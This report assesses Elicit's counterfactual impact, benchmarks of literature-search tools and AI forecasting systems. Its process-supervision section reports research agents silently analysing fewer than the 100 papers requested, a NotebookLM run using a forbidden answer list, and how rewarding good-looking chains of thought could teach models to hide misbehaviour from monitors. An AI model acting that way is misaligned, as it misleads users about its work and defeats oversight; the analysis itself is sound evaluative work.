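Elicit was almost three years ahead at finding and summarising papers, but it had no lead over Google or OpenAI in the more complex function that defines deep research, writing automatic reports. It was also late to search the web. Its reports still added something. Tay points out that OpenAI's tool could not read papers behind paywalls and sometimes cited blogs and library guides, whereas Elicit cited only academic work and let paying users edit each step.

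Three years is an upper bound even for that function. Stanford University's STORM, which writes Wikipedia-style articles from internet searches, was available in early 2024. Tay's library had also introduced its researchers to Undermind, SciSpace and Scite, all of which help people find or digest papers. Users who lost Elicit in 2024 would have had several alternatives.

OpenAI was also working on cited question answering early. Ought's 2022 essay mentions WebGPT, an OpenAI research prototype that learned to search the web in whatever way led to highly rated answers. OpenAI had this prototype at about the time Elicit's workflow appeared, so it probably didn't need Elicit to give it the idea. Elicit might still have shown that researchers would use such a product. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, invested in Elicit in 2023, and Elicit listed OpenAI among the companies where people used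 it, so Google and OpenAI both had a chance to notice, but neither fact shows that Elicit changed when either company released a product.

The lead was also longest when Elicit had the fewest users. One person using the tool for one month counts as one user-month. By a rough calculation, about 86% of Elicit's user-months before Google's launch came after September 2023 if monthly users grew at a steady percentage rate between the published figures, or about 72% if they grew in a straight line. Most of the benefit from Elicit's head start therefore came in the last 15 months before Google's launch, when the alternatives were multiplying.

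Elicit has also displaced smaller tools. It reports that one healthcare communications agency switched from a PubMed connection it had built itself to Elicit's API, because the results were more useful and covered more papers. The specialised tool disappeared even though no frontier developer was involved. In the formula, Elicit's contribution to the agency is only the improvement over the PubMed connection. The agency expects its new system to save 80% of the time it spends preparing pitches to drug companies, but some of that saving would have come from the old connection.

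### Did supervising reasoning steps spread?

Frontier developers have researched process supervision. In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compared process-based and outcome-based feedback on mathematical word problems. OpenAI later trained one model to grade each step of a mathematical solution and another to grade only the final answer. It found the step-by-step grader much more reliable, but said it was unknown how far this would hold outside mathematics.

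Ought may have contributed to this. Jonathan Uesato, the DeepMind paper's lead author, discussed the subject with Ought and commented on a draft of its 2022 essay. But ideas could have passed in either direction, and a researcher already interested in the question might have run the same study without Ought.

Frontier training has since gone mostly the other way. Stuhlmüller says in The Cognitive Revolution that the leading models are trained on outcomes. He describes how Elicit's team asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team later asked how many papers they had analysed, the models replied that they had not done all 100. A reader who saw only the finished report would have had no reason to suspect that any were missing. This is an anecdote from a competitor, but it describes the failure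 that Ought expected from systems rewarded for how their results look.

Stuhlmüller guesses that frontier developers often grade final reports for signs of expert reasoning, but he thinks they rarely check whether the model followed a process that someone would have expected, in advance, to give a good answer. He says he has no inside knowledge of how they train their models.

There is now also a safety argument against some forms of process supervision. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, points out that developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading it. If they rewarded chains of thought that looked good, a model might keep misbehaving but stop writing about it, so developers who want honest reasoning have a reason not to train models on how their reasoning looks.

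Stuhlmüller answers that the chain of thought is only one part of the process. An observer can also see which tools a model used and which pages it opened. If the model draws a conclusion that depends on a paper's methods without opening the methods section, its reasoning was faulty, whatever the chain of thought contains. He would also like models to attach "certificates" to their answers, such as an account of how the conclusion would change if an input changed. Mathematics already has proofs that a computer can check, but certificates are poorly developed for less exact subjects.

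Elicit has settled on a mixture of process supervision and outcome-based training. Its agent runs on outcome-trained models, but it writes its plan as a short program in a language that Elicit designed. The program might have other agents screen every paper in a set and then extract data from each one. Ordinary software runs the program, so no paper gets skipped. Stuhlmüller believes Anthropic has recently launched a workflows feature with similar properties. Process supervision thus seems to be continuing in the software that directs the models, while outcome-based training is displacing it in the models themselves. This gives users some of the transparency Ought wanted, but it does much less about the danger Ought worried about most, that training itself would teach powerful models to game their goals.

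This also affects how soon general products might be able to do what Elicit does now. Stuhlmüller expects them to struggle for a while with questions such as whether any paper refutes a claim. If the answer is no, the reader has no paper to check and has to know that the search would have found one if it existed. He calls this hard to predict, though, and a workflow feature from a frontier developer would remove part of the difficulty.

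### Did safety research gain more than other work?

The commenter who questioned Ought's commercial aims in 2022 also worried that Elicit might make armies and careless companies more competent, or speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research.

Ought wanted careless users to use Elicit, according to a reply in its discussion, because the tool should help them reason better and notice more of the unintended consequences of their actions. Everyone is, in a sense, a careless actor at present, the reply argued, and the hope was that people would take up good reasoning if it became easy enough. Ought also intended to favour more altruistic users when deciding whom to work with, and to monitor use to prevent misuse. The commenter was still uneasy, because important actors seldom seem to care enough about catastrophic risks even when they can predict them fairly well, as with pandemics,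 and a better research tool doesn't change what people care about.

The founder argued that Elicit could greatly speed up AI development only if it were extremely useful, in which case it would also be extremely useful for safety research. That is true, but it doesn't show that safety would benefit more. If ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and Elicit saves each of them an hour a week, capabilities research gains ten hours for every hour safety research gains. To shift the balance towards safety, Elicit has to help safety researchers more than it helps capabilities researchers, or help them with something that matters more.

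Ought accepted that this would take deliberate effort. It planned to focus on safety-related research, especially conceptual work, and admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". In October 2023 Elicit still listed support for technical alignment research among its contributions, but as a narrow part of a broader aim to improve AI policy, coordination and decisions in general. The products it has launched since mostly address other needs.

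The least supported of Ought's original claims is that safety researchers benefited more than others. Total user numbers can't settle this. A fair test would compare how much safety researchers and other AI researchers use Elicit, and what each group would have used without it. Most people in both groups are comfortable with software and would presumably be among the first to switch to a general assistant, so Elicit's lead may have been shorter for them than for, say, toxicologists.

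### Whom Elicit serves now

Byun says academics and individual researchers are still Elicit's largest group of users. But when Elicit announced its 2025 funding round, it promised to expand beyond academic research and help institutions make high-stakes decisions as AI reshapes the economy. The expansion has gone furthest in the drug industry. By April 2026, Elicit had held more than 500 conversations with leading pharmaceutical companies and outside advisers, according to its blog's index.

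The customers in its advertising show the same shift. Elicit described ten users in total when it launched the API and the Research Agent. Four work at drug companies, and the others are a strategy adviser, a patent attorney, a venture investor, a life-sciences investor, the healthcare communications agency and an engineering PhD student. None works in government or AI safety. Companies choose such examples to attract buyers, so the list is better evidence of the market Elicit is after than of its users as a whole. Access also depends on budget. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) presents shared projects and sessions as the way for teams to build up knowledge over time, but they are available only to organisations on the two most expensive plans.

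Commercial funding probably didn't cause all of this. A nonprofit with the same ambitions would also have needed money for staff and computing, and drug companies do make consequential decisions from messy evidence. But revenue clearly affects which problems Elicit takes on first. Elicit says in its 2026 investor update that it can't start with problems with poor revenue potential, and that organisations prefer to buy things with measurable payoffs. Many of the policy and safety decisions that Ought had in mind in 2022 have neither a large budget nor a measurable payoff.

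Elicit's main market also conflicts with Ought's stated aim of making AI more helpful for research, planning and decisions than for persuasion. Elicit acknowledges in its investor update that health economics is "significantly about persuasion", because drug companies use it to convince authorities that a product is worth buying. It proposes to help regulators as well, so that each side has to meet a higher standard of reasoning. Elicit's home page now lists policy and government among the sectors it supports, but the plan will work only if regulators use the tool about as well as the companies whose claims they assess.

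## Tests of specialised and general tools for finding and reviewing literature

A drug company that pays for Elicit could cancel its subscription and give its analysts ChatGPT or Claude instead. How much it would lose, if anything, depends on what specialised tools can still do that general assistants can't. Several research teams have tested these tools, but most of the tests cover only specialised tools or only general assistants.

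Most of these tests report recall and precision. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that a tool finds, and precision is the share of the papers it returns that are relevant. Suppose 20 papers are relevant to a question. A tool that returns 10 papers, 8 of them relevant, has a recall of 40% and a precision of 80%. If it returned 100 papers, 16 of them relevant, its recall would double to 80% but its precision would fall to 16%. Some researchers combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 53% for the 10-paper list and 27% for the 100-paper list.

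An adviser who wants three good studies quickly mostly needs precision, while someone writing a systematic review needs recall, because one missed trial can change the conclusion. Recall is harder to measure, since the tester has to know every relevant paper in advance. Many testers therefore take a published review and treat the papers it covers as the full set of relevant papers.

### What a library login changed

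Al Kalbani and colleagues, a team led from the University of Manchester, tested whether five AI tools could find the same articles as a 2025 review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The review identified 102 articles that use this exact phrase. The tools all received the same prompt and had to search without seeing the review. Two of them, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser. The researchers later ran these two again after signing in to Manchester's library subscriptions.

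| Tool | Model | Articles found, of 102 | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| Deep research in ChatGPT | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Research in Claude | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |

Without the login, the best tool had a recall of 41%, and all five together found only 57 articles. Every article that ChatGPT, Codex and the two Claude tools listed was among the 102, so their precision was 100%. Gemini's report gave a total of 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

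Access limited what the two coding agents found much more than the model did. Before the login, the two tools running GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the two running Claude Opus 5, but the login cut the gap between the coding agents from 27 articles to 3.

Some of the barriers had little to do with AI. The publisher Wiley had 62 of the articles on its platform. With the login, Codex's count there rose from 21 to 53 and Claude Code's from 12 to 53. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which the site did not block, found 8. Databases also differ in what they search. Web of Science covers only titles, abstracts and keywords and returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar covers full text and returned 183.

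The login gave the agents access both to the subscriptions and to websites that had blocked them, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The test covered one topic and ran each tool once. The task also makes access unusually important, because a tool can find an exact phrase only if it can search the full text. Someone looking for trials of a named drug can often recognise them from free abstracts, so a login would presumably help them less.

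The researchers didn't test any specialised academic tools. Their result shows a weakness in general assistants, but not that Elicit or its rivals overcome it, because specialised tools also need permission to read paywalled articles. The result may even favour general agents at a university, where they can use the library's subscriptions. An analyst at a small nonprofit has no such access, so a specialised tool with a good full-text index could add more for her.

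### Missed papers in an open field

Paywalls can't explain every missed paper. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general deep research products, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, on 72 highly cited surveys about large language models. Most papers in that field are free to read on the repository arXiv. Each agent received a survey's topic and had to find the papers that experts had cited and sort them into a hierarchy of subjects.

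OpenAI's deep research mode, then running on the model o3, had the highest recall, at 20.9%, with 29.3% precision. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest recall, at 3.2%. The researchers later tested three newer models with a somewhat different prompt. Qwen3.8-Max reached 25.1% recall, but it listed 171 papers per survey and its precision was only 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Codex used to find 82 of the Manchester articles, reached 23.8% recall and 13.7% precision. None of the three beat o3's F1 score of 24.4%.

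These figures probably make the agents look worse than they are, because an expert's choice of references is partly a matter of taste, and another expert writing on the same topic would have cited different papers. This also makes the task hard. To match an expert's references, an agent has to judge which papers matter, whereas checking whether an article contains the words "Spanish plume" takes no such judgement.

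### Judging and writing up the papers

The Manchester-led team also gave PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool built a database with one row per article, including a quotation and its page number. The published review had classed 18 articles as discussing the Spanish plume substantially and the other 84 as mentioning it in passing. All three tools classed those 18 as substantial, but Codex did the same for 79% of the passing mentions, NotebookLM for 77% and Claude Code for 40%. Even Claude Code's database would have given a reader 52 supposedly important articles to study instead of 18.

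The tools copied text much more reliably than they judged it. Every quotation in the databases from Codex and Claude Code matched the article word for word, and 94 of NotebookLM's 101 quotations did too.

Each tool then wrote a synthesis of the literature on ten themes. Two experts scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool wrote each one. One expert, the lead author of the published review, gave Claude Code an average of 4.3, NotebookLM 3.7 and Codex 3.3. The other, who had no part in that review, gave all three tools averages between 2.8 and 2.9. Both experts rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight.

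All three syntheses overstated how far the literature agrees, although the researchers had prompted the tools not to claim a consensus that the sources didn't show. One synthesis wrongly called the plume a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do. The term originally meant warm, dry air above a moist layer, and it took an expert to notice the error. The researchers think the syntheses may lack insight partly because the prompt penalised unsupported statements and didn't call for interpretation.

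Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave models the exact papers the experts had cited. The experts' hierarchies had 4.86 levels on average, while the models' averages across 70 runs ranged from 2.99 to 3.97. When asked for more depth, GPT-5 matched the experts' average by splitting the papers into groups so small that two-thirds of its lowest categories held a single paper. Two graduate students who did the same task for ten surveys came much closer to the experts' hierarchies than any model. A specialised tool that runs on the same models will have these weaknesses too, unless its procedure makes up for them.

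### Tests that include specialised tools

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, asked 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare pairs of anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. From about 3,000 judgements, the researchers calculated chess-style ratings, in which a bigger gap means the higher-rated side should win more often. AI systems won 23% of the decisive comparisons with human drafts. For overall usefulness, human drafts scored 1,669 and GPT-5.2, the best general system, scored 1,449. OpenAI's deep research mode scored 874, below the 1,136 for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a plain language model, so a research mode doesn't guarantee a better review.

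The two systems the researchers count as specialised are SurveyForge and LangChain's Open Deep Research, whose name suggests a general agent. Neither is a commercial product like Elicit. On a smaller set of topics, SurveyForge was rated 1,806 and Open Deep Research 1,833, compared with 1,912 for human drafts and an average of 1,512 for general agents.

The specialised systems might look weaker against the best general agent than against that average. Open Deep Research was 321 points above it, but in the main test GPT-5.2 was 268 points above the average for general agents. Ratings from different sets of topics aren't strictly comparable, so the two specialised systems may have had a small lead over GPT-5.2 or none.

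The tools tested on AstaBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit institute Ai2, include commercial ones. The benchmark has more than 2,400 research problems and a standard set of search tools that let agents search the same collection of papers up to the same date (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025). Without this control, a tester can't tell whether the winning agent reasoned better or had better sources. The control doesn't extend to closed products that use their own search.

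Ai2's *AstaBench* reported results for 57 agents in August 2025. On scientific questions that need a long answer, Elicit, SciSpace and Ai2's own Scholar QA all scored about 85% or higher. The other commercial research tools did no better than a simple agent with access to a comprehensive index of papers. A simple agent here is a good general model that searches, reads the results and decides what to do next. Specialisation made a bigger difference to finding papers. In one of the two search tests, Ai2's Paper Finder scored more than twice as high as the best simple agent.

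Ai2 was testing its own products. When it changed the search instructions in October 2025 to reflect the scoring more fairly, the general agents did better at finding papers, though Paper Finder stayed well ahead. Ai2 also uses an AI model to grade answers. Zhao and colleagues found that an AI judge can reverse experts' preferences. Their judge gave human drafts a rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490. Ai2 gives its judge a description of what a good answer to each question should contain, which should reduce this problem. Ai2's scores are also more than a year old, and the best general agent at the time ran on GPT-5, so they are weak evidence of the size of the gap now.

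*Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026), a more recent comparison published by Elicit, used 5,486 questions from BioASQ, a widely used test of biomedical search. In the first 50 results, Elicit found 60.3% of the relevant papers on average, and the search company Exa found 40.3%. Exa was the only rival that returned enough results to compare at that length. Elicit's lead was much smaller in the first ten results, where it found 39.1% and the next-best service, Perplexity's, found 35.7%.

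Elicit ran this test itself and compared its search with web search services, not research assistants. ChatGPT's deep research mode would run many searches on a question and read the results, so a better single search doesn't necessarily produce a better final list. The test result is more relevant to developers who want to build a search service into their own agents, a market that Elicit entered with its API.

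Elicit also tested its systematic review tool on 994 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. It reports 95% recall for the search, 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full texts and 96% for extracting data. If each figure is the share of relevant material that the tool handles correctly at that stage, and errors at different stages are unrelated, about 91% of the relevant studies would reach the final set, and the review would contain about 88% of the relevant data in correct form.

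Outsiders have measured other parts of Elicit's work. Elicit's free plan did worse than ChatGPT-5 on short reading lists in the cardiologists' comparison, while Ai2 placed Elicit among the three best tools for answering questions. Neither tested a full systematic review. Lieberum and colleagues, cited by Al Kalbani and colleagues, counted 37 studies that used language models for systematic reviews in health. The researchers who ran those studies called the models promising in 54% of cases and unpromising in 22%.

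Any test that uses a published review as its answer key also has to stop the tool from finding that review and copying its references. In *TaxoBench*, agents retrieved the source survey in 119 of 504 runs. The Manchester-led team discarded a NotebookLM search because the tool had used the public list of the 102 articles despite being told not to. Elicit's test has the same risk, since Cochrane's reviews are easy to find online.

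### Which advantages might last

A specialised tool could outperform a general assistant because it has papers the assistant can't access, searches them better, follows a procedure that people can check, or runs on a better model. Most of the tests don't separate these advantages, though a general assistant could match some more easily than others.

An index of freely available papers is unlikely to give a specialised tool a lasting advantage. Ai2's *Agent Tools* lets any agent search more than 225 million papers. *DeepXiv-SDK* (Qian, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a free service that covers all of arXiv and adds new papers daily. An agent can use it to look at a paper's outline, or read one section, before processing the whole text. With services like these, a general assistant can use a good index without its developer having to build one.

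Paywalled text is harder to get. Ai2's index has the full text of only about 12 million papers, roughly one in 20. Publishers' contracts control access to much of the rest, and better models won't change that, so the barrier should last. But it needn't favour specialised tools. In the Manchester-led test, general agents reached paywalled papers with a library login, and frontier developers can buy licences too. A specialised tool would keep an advantage only if it had access rights that others couldn't get, and none of these tests shows a tool with such rights.

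The choice of search method can make a large difference to which papers an agent finds. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had the same agent look for particular papers in a fixed collection and changed only the search method. The agent found the right paper 81.2% of the time with BM25, a keyword-matching method from the 1990s, but only 63.0% and 49.3% of the time with two newer methods built on language models. The agent wrote its queries as strings of keywords, which suited BM25. On broader questions the gaps were smaller, and one of the newer methods did slightly better than BM25.

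The agent also did better with BM25 and the fixed collection than with ordinary web search. On healthcare questions, for example, its score rose from 58.0% to 88.8%. But Hu and colleagues had built the collection to contain the answers, so a good index would add less than this in practice.

A specialist that finds a better search method can gain a lead, as Paper Finder did in 2025 and Elicit seems to have done on BioASQ. It is unclear how long such a lead lasts, because nobody has repeated these comparisons over several generations of models. The best method depends on how the agent writes its queries, so a toolmaker may have to change its search method when it changes its model. Some specialised tools have also been slow to adapt. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Tay criticises most academic deep research tools of the time, including Paper Finder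 and Google's Scholar Labs, for running fixed workflows that limited what they could handle.

A fixed workflow can also help someone who has to defend a review to a journal or a regulator. That person couldn't use the 19 articles that Gemini counted but didn't name. The Manchester-led researchers could check every quotation in the tools' databases with a script, because each came with its article and page. They had to check quotations in the written syntheses by hand, and found that NotebookLM had attributed a sentence to an article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

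But general agents can follow a checkable procedure if someone designs it for them. Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each filled in the 102 rows of their databases using the researchers' 17-column template. A specialised tool saves its users from designing the procedure and lets them apply the same rules to every review. This advantage could outlast several generations of models, because it depends partly on what journals and regulators demand. That is a plausible guess, since none of these tests compares how easily someone can audit the work of specialised and general tools. Frontier developers could also sell ready-made procedures.

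The model strongly affects the quality of a review, but it rarely gives a specialist an advantage, since most toolmakers buy the same models. A new model can even shrink a specialist's lead. Scholar QA did worse when Ai2 ran it on GPT-5 than it had with earlier models, while the simple agent did much better. Ai2 suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to work the way simple agents do. If developers keep training models for their own style of agent, a specialist may have to rebuild its scaffold after each major release just to maintain its performance.

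## Forecasting tools and the forecasting ability of general models

Forecasting is a better test of what a scaffold adds than literature search is. Every question eventually gets a definite answer, so forecasts can be scored without relying on expert opinion. Metaculus has also tested general models and specialised systems on the same questions since 2024.

### From question to probability

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described a system whose main steps many later systems share. A model split a question, such as whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before May 2023, into smaller questions and wrote search queries for them. The system fetched news articles, discarded those that a cheaper model judged irrelevant and summarised the rest. It then collected several separate probabilities and averaged them, limiting the influence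 of extreme answers. Some of the probabilities came from a model with extra training on reasoning that had led to more accurate forecasts than the human crowd's.

Averaging helps because two runs of the same system can find different evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run noticed that the site used static map images, which someone would have to redraw, and answered 28%. The other four missed this, and the average of all five was 57%. The site did not make the change, so the average did worse than the best run. But nobody can identify the best run in advance, and across 400 questions accuracy rose with the number of runs.

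Many systems finish with a calibration step. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. If a system's past forecasts were overconfident or underconfident, a formula fitted to those forecasts and their outcomes can correct new ones. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that this slightly but clearly improved its bots' accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Murphy found no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the benefit may depend on the model.

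The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance to a ceasefire that takes place and a 30% chance to a strike that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is 0.065. Answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25. Answering 99% and 60% would have scored 0.18, because the first forecast is nearly perfect but the second has a squared error of 0.36.

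Some results use the Brier Index instead, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The 80% and 30% forecasts together score 74.5, and answering 50% every time scores 50. Scores on different sets of questions can't be compared using either measure, because they depend partly on how hard the questions are. In Murphy's data, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores.

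### Splitting the gain between model and scaffold

Researchers can separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's by testing an older and a newer model, each with a plain prompt and with the same scaffold. The difference between the newer model's two scores is what the scaffold adds now. If the newer model with a plain prompt matches the older one with the scaffold, the tool's users had the newer model's accuracy before its release.

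The 2024 system provides two of the four scores. On 914 questions, GPT-4 with a plain prompt had a Brier score of 0.208, the full system had 0.179 and the human crowd had 0.149. The system closed about half the gap to the crowd. Much of its advantage probably came from searching for news, since the plain model couldn't look anything up.

Murphy's experiment comes closer to fully separating the scaffold's effect from the model's, although it tests only one part of a scaffold. The agent keeps a summary of its probability estimate, the evidence on each side and the questions still open, and updates it after every search. Murphy compared it with an agent that had the same search tools but no summary. Murphy averaged five runs of each agent on about 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark to which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute keeps adding new questions.

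| Model | Brier Index without the summary | With the summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 72.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 73.2 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 | −0.4 |

Flash is smaller and slightly older than Pro, but the same arithmetic applies. Going from Flash without the summary to Pro with it gained 2.9 points. If the summary is added first, it accounts for 2.0 points and the change of model for 0.9. If the model is changed first, that change accounts for none of the gain and the summary for all of it. The split depends on the order because Pro benefited more from the summary than Flash did.

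GPT-5.4 was the best of the three without the summary and the worst with it, although its drop in score was small enough to be due to chance. A toolmaker who switched from Gemini to GPT-5.4 without retesting would have kept the summary even though it no longer helped. *SocietyBench* (2026) found something similar with ByteDance's Doubao: three agent frameworks lowered its score by between 0.3 and 2.9 points, leaving it well below the leading models.

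Metaculus has a longer record. In each tournament it enters a group of bots that run different models on the same prompt of about 30 lines. Most of these bots search the news, make five forecasts and submit an aggregate. This method, the core of the system Halawi and colleagues built in 2024, is now the baseline that a specialised system has to beat.

Metaculus measures accuracy in peer-score points, which show how much better or worse a forecaster did than others on the same questions. On the fixed prompt, the models improved by about 16 points in the 18 months between the releases of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, or about 0.9 points a month. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best specialised bots beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus therefore estimates that a good scaffold is equivalent to around nine months of model progress, and the 5-to-11-point spread gives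 a range of roughly 6 to 12 months.

That estimate is probably a little generous, because it uses the bots that finished at the top, some of which will have been lucky. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems but doesn't show a calculation.

Scaffolds also seem to matter more than they used to. The best bot on the fixed prompt finished 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four tournaments, according to Metaculus. It fell to 14th in autumn 2025 and 18th in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* attributes the drop to models getting much better at using forecasting scaffolds. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covered 39 bot makers, suggests that scaffolds also matter more because bots differ mainly in their scaffolds once nearly everyone uses a frontier model.

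Part of the fall may still be due to the models. The best fixed-prompt bot in spring 2026 ran on GPT-5.1. The ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. They could also change their model and scaffold during the season, so the tournament can't show how the winning scaffolds would have done with an older model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research, calls on builders to test each component separately and publish costs alongside accuracy.

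### AI against expert forecasters

AI systems are now about level with expert forecasters on ordinary questions about current events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still reported a clear gap on ForecastBench. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

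Parity came a little earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and the startup Cassi were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events and need more judgement than questions generated from economic or conflict data.

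The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on questions written since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also says that its estimates become less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

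Another weakness of the market questions is that the systems can see the current market price and could simply repeat it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 ForecastBench entries scored worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of forecasters on the benchmark (527), Dominus found that none clearly beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Murphy's agent clearly beat a simple baseline overall, but its 2.3-point lead over the market price could have been chance. A good score on these questions therefore shows that a system is about as accurate as the market. It is weak evidence that the system would do as well on questions with no market, where a government would need it most.

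Metaculus avoids both problems by asking its professional forecasters (Pros) and the bots the same new questions and hiding the Pros' answers from the bots. It compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions. To calculate the score, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

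In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.0, meaning that on a typical question they gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026, they scored −1.25 on 99 questions, or about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the latest tournament, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

The best human forecasters still beat the best bots. Four of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in the spring. A bot team's score also depends heavily on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

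Both specialist companies and amateurs did well in these tournaments. In spring 2026 Preseen came second, Mantic fourth and Cassi sixth among 173 bots. FutureSearch's average would have placed it in the top five, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st. Seven of the ten best bot makers were hobbyists, including two of the top three.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

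### What frontier developers do themselves

Anyone can ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for a probability. At least two frontier developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, have also submitted systems to the ForecastBench leaderboard, which allows tools, extra training and combinations of models. Until shortly before July 2026, Google DeepMind's system was the only entry ranked above superforecasters on the leaderboard's preliminary table for automatically generated questions. Neither system was far behind Cassi's, so specialists are no longer the only ones building competitive forecasting systems.

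Forecasting also suits reinforcement learning, because each forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. Mantic trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on resolved questions and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, level with Gemini 3 Pro. A frontier developer could do the same with a stronger model and far more computing power. Forethought expects automated research to improve forecasting tools without much difficulty, because accuracy is easy to check and companies probably already want to invest.

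It is less clear how much the nonprofit benchmarks have influenced developers. According to Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, OpenAI and Anthropic donated API credits to the contestants, but this doesn't show that either company trains its models to forecast better. Epoch AI tracks ForecastBench, which makes the scores more visible, but Epoch AI is an outside observer. Stronger evidence would be a ForecastBench or Metaculus score in a developer's report on a new model. The entries from xAI and Google DeepMind are the clearest sign of interest so far, but they don't show whether either company would have worked on forecasting anyway.

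### Which outputs have kept their value

Individual scaffolds have become outdated quickly. The steps that set the 2024 system apart are now standard, and later refinements haven't always improved forecasts on new questions. Metaculus used automated search to find a prompt for GPT-4.1 that looked better than the original when judged against the crowd's forecasts, but in live use it scored 2.8 points per question, while the original scored 4.7. Metaculus has also found no search provider that is reliably better than the others.

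There is still a good case for using a scaffold. Nine months is a long lead when models improve this fast, and the lead seems to have grown in 2025 and 2026 as toolmakers moved to newer models.

Scaffolds are also cheap to run. In autumn 2025 the top 15 prize winners spent about $1.40 a question, compared with $0.50 for winners in the bottom half. An agency with 1,000 questions would pay about $900 more for the more expensive scaffolds. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. The extra spending on scaffolds may not have caused the better results, but a small improvement on one important decision would cover the $900.

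Some of the benefit comes from reliability more than from better reasoning. When Murphy tried the agent with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on market questions, it submitted a forecast in 82.4% of cases with the running summary and only 6.2% without it. Murphy left these results out of the main comparison because the summary was mostly preventing failed runs, but an official who needs an answer would still value that. Small specialised models can offer other advantages. Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* (2026) advertises one that runs on a single graphics processor and can be kept on a customer's own cloud, which would suit an agency with confidential data.

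A scaffold can be worth using even if a particular builder adds very little. In the spring tournament, teams of two to ten top bots did about equally well against the Pros, so losing one builder would hardly have changed the result. The 11th-place bot was open source, so anyone could have copied it. Development time barely correlated with scores in the autumn 2025 survey, and some top-ten bots had taken less than 40 hours to build. A philanthropist who pays for one more general forecasting scaffold is mostly paying for something that hobbyists and startups already provide. The case for funding is better if the money gets an existing scaffold to people who wouldn't otherwise use one.

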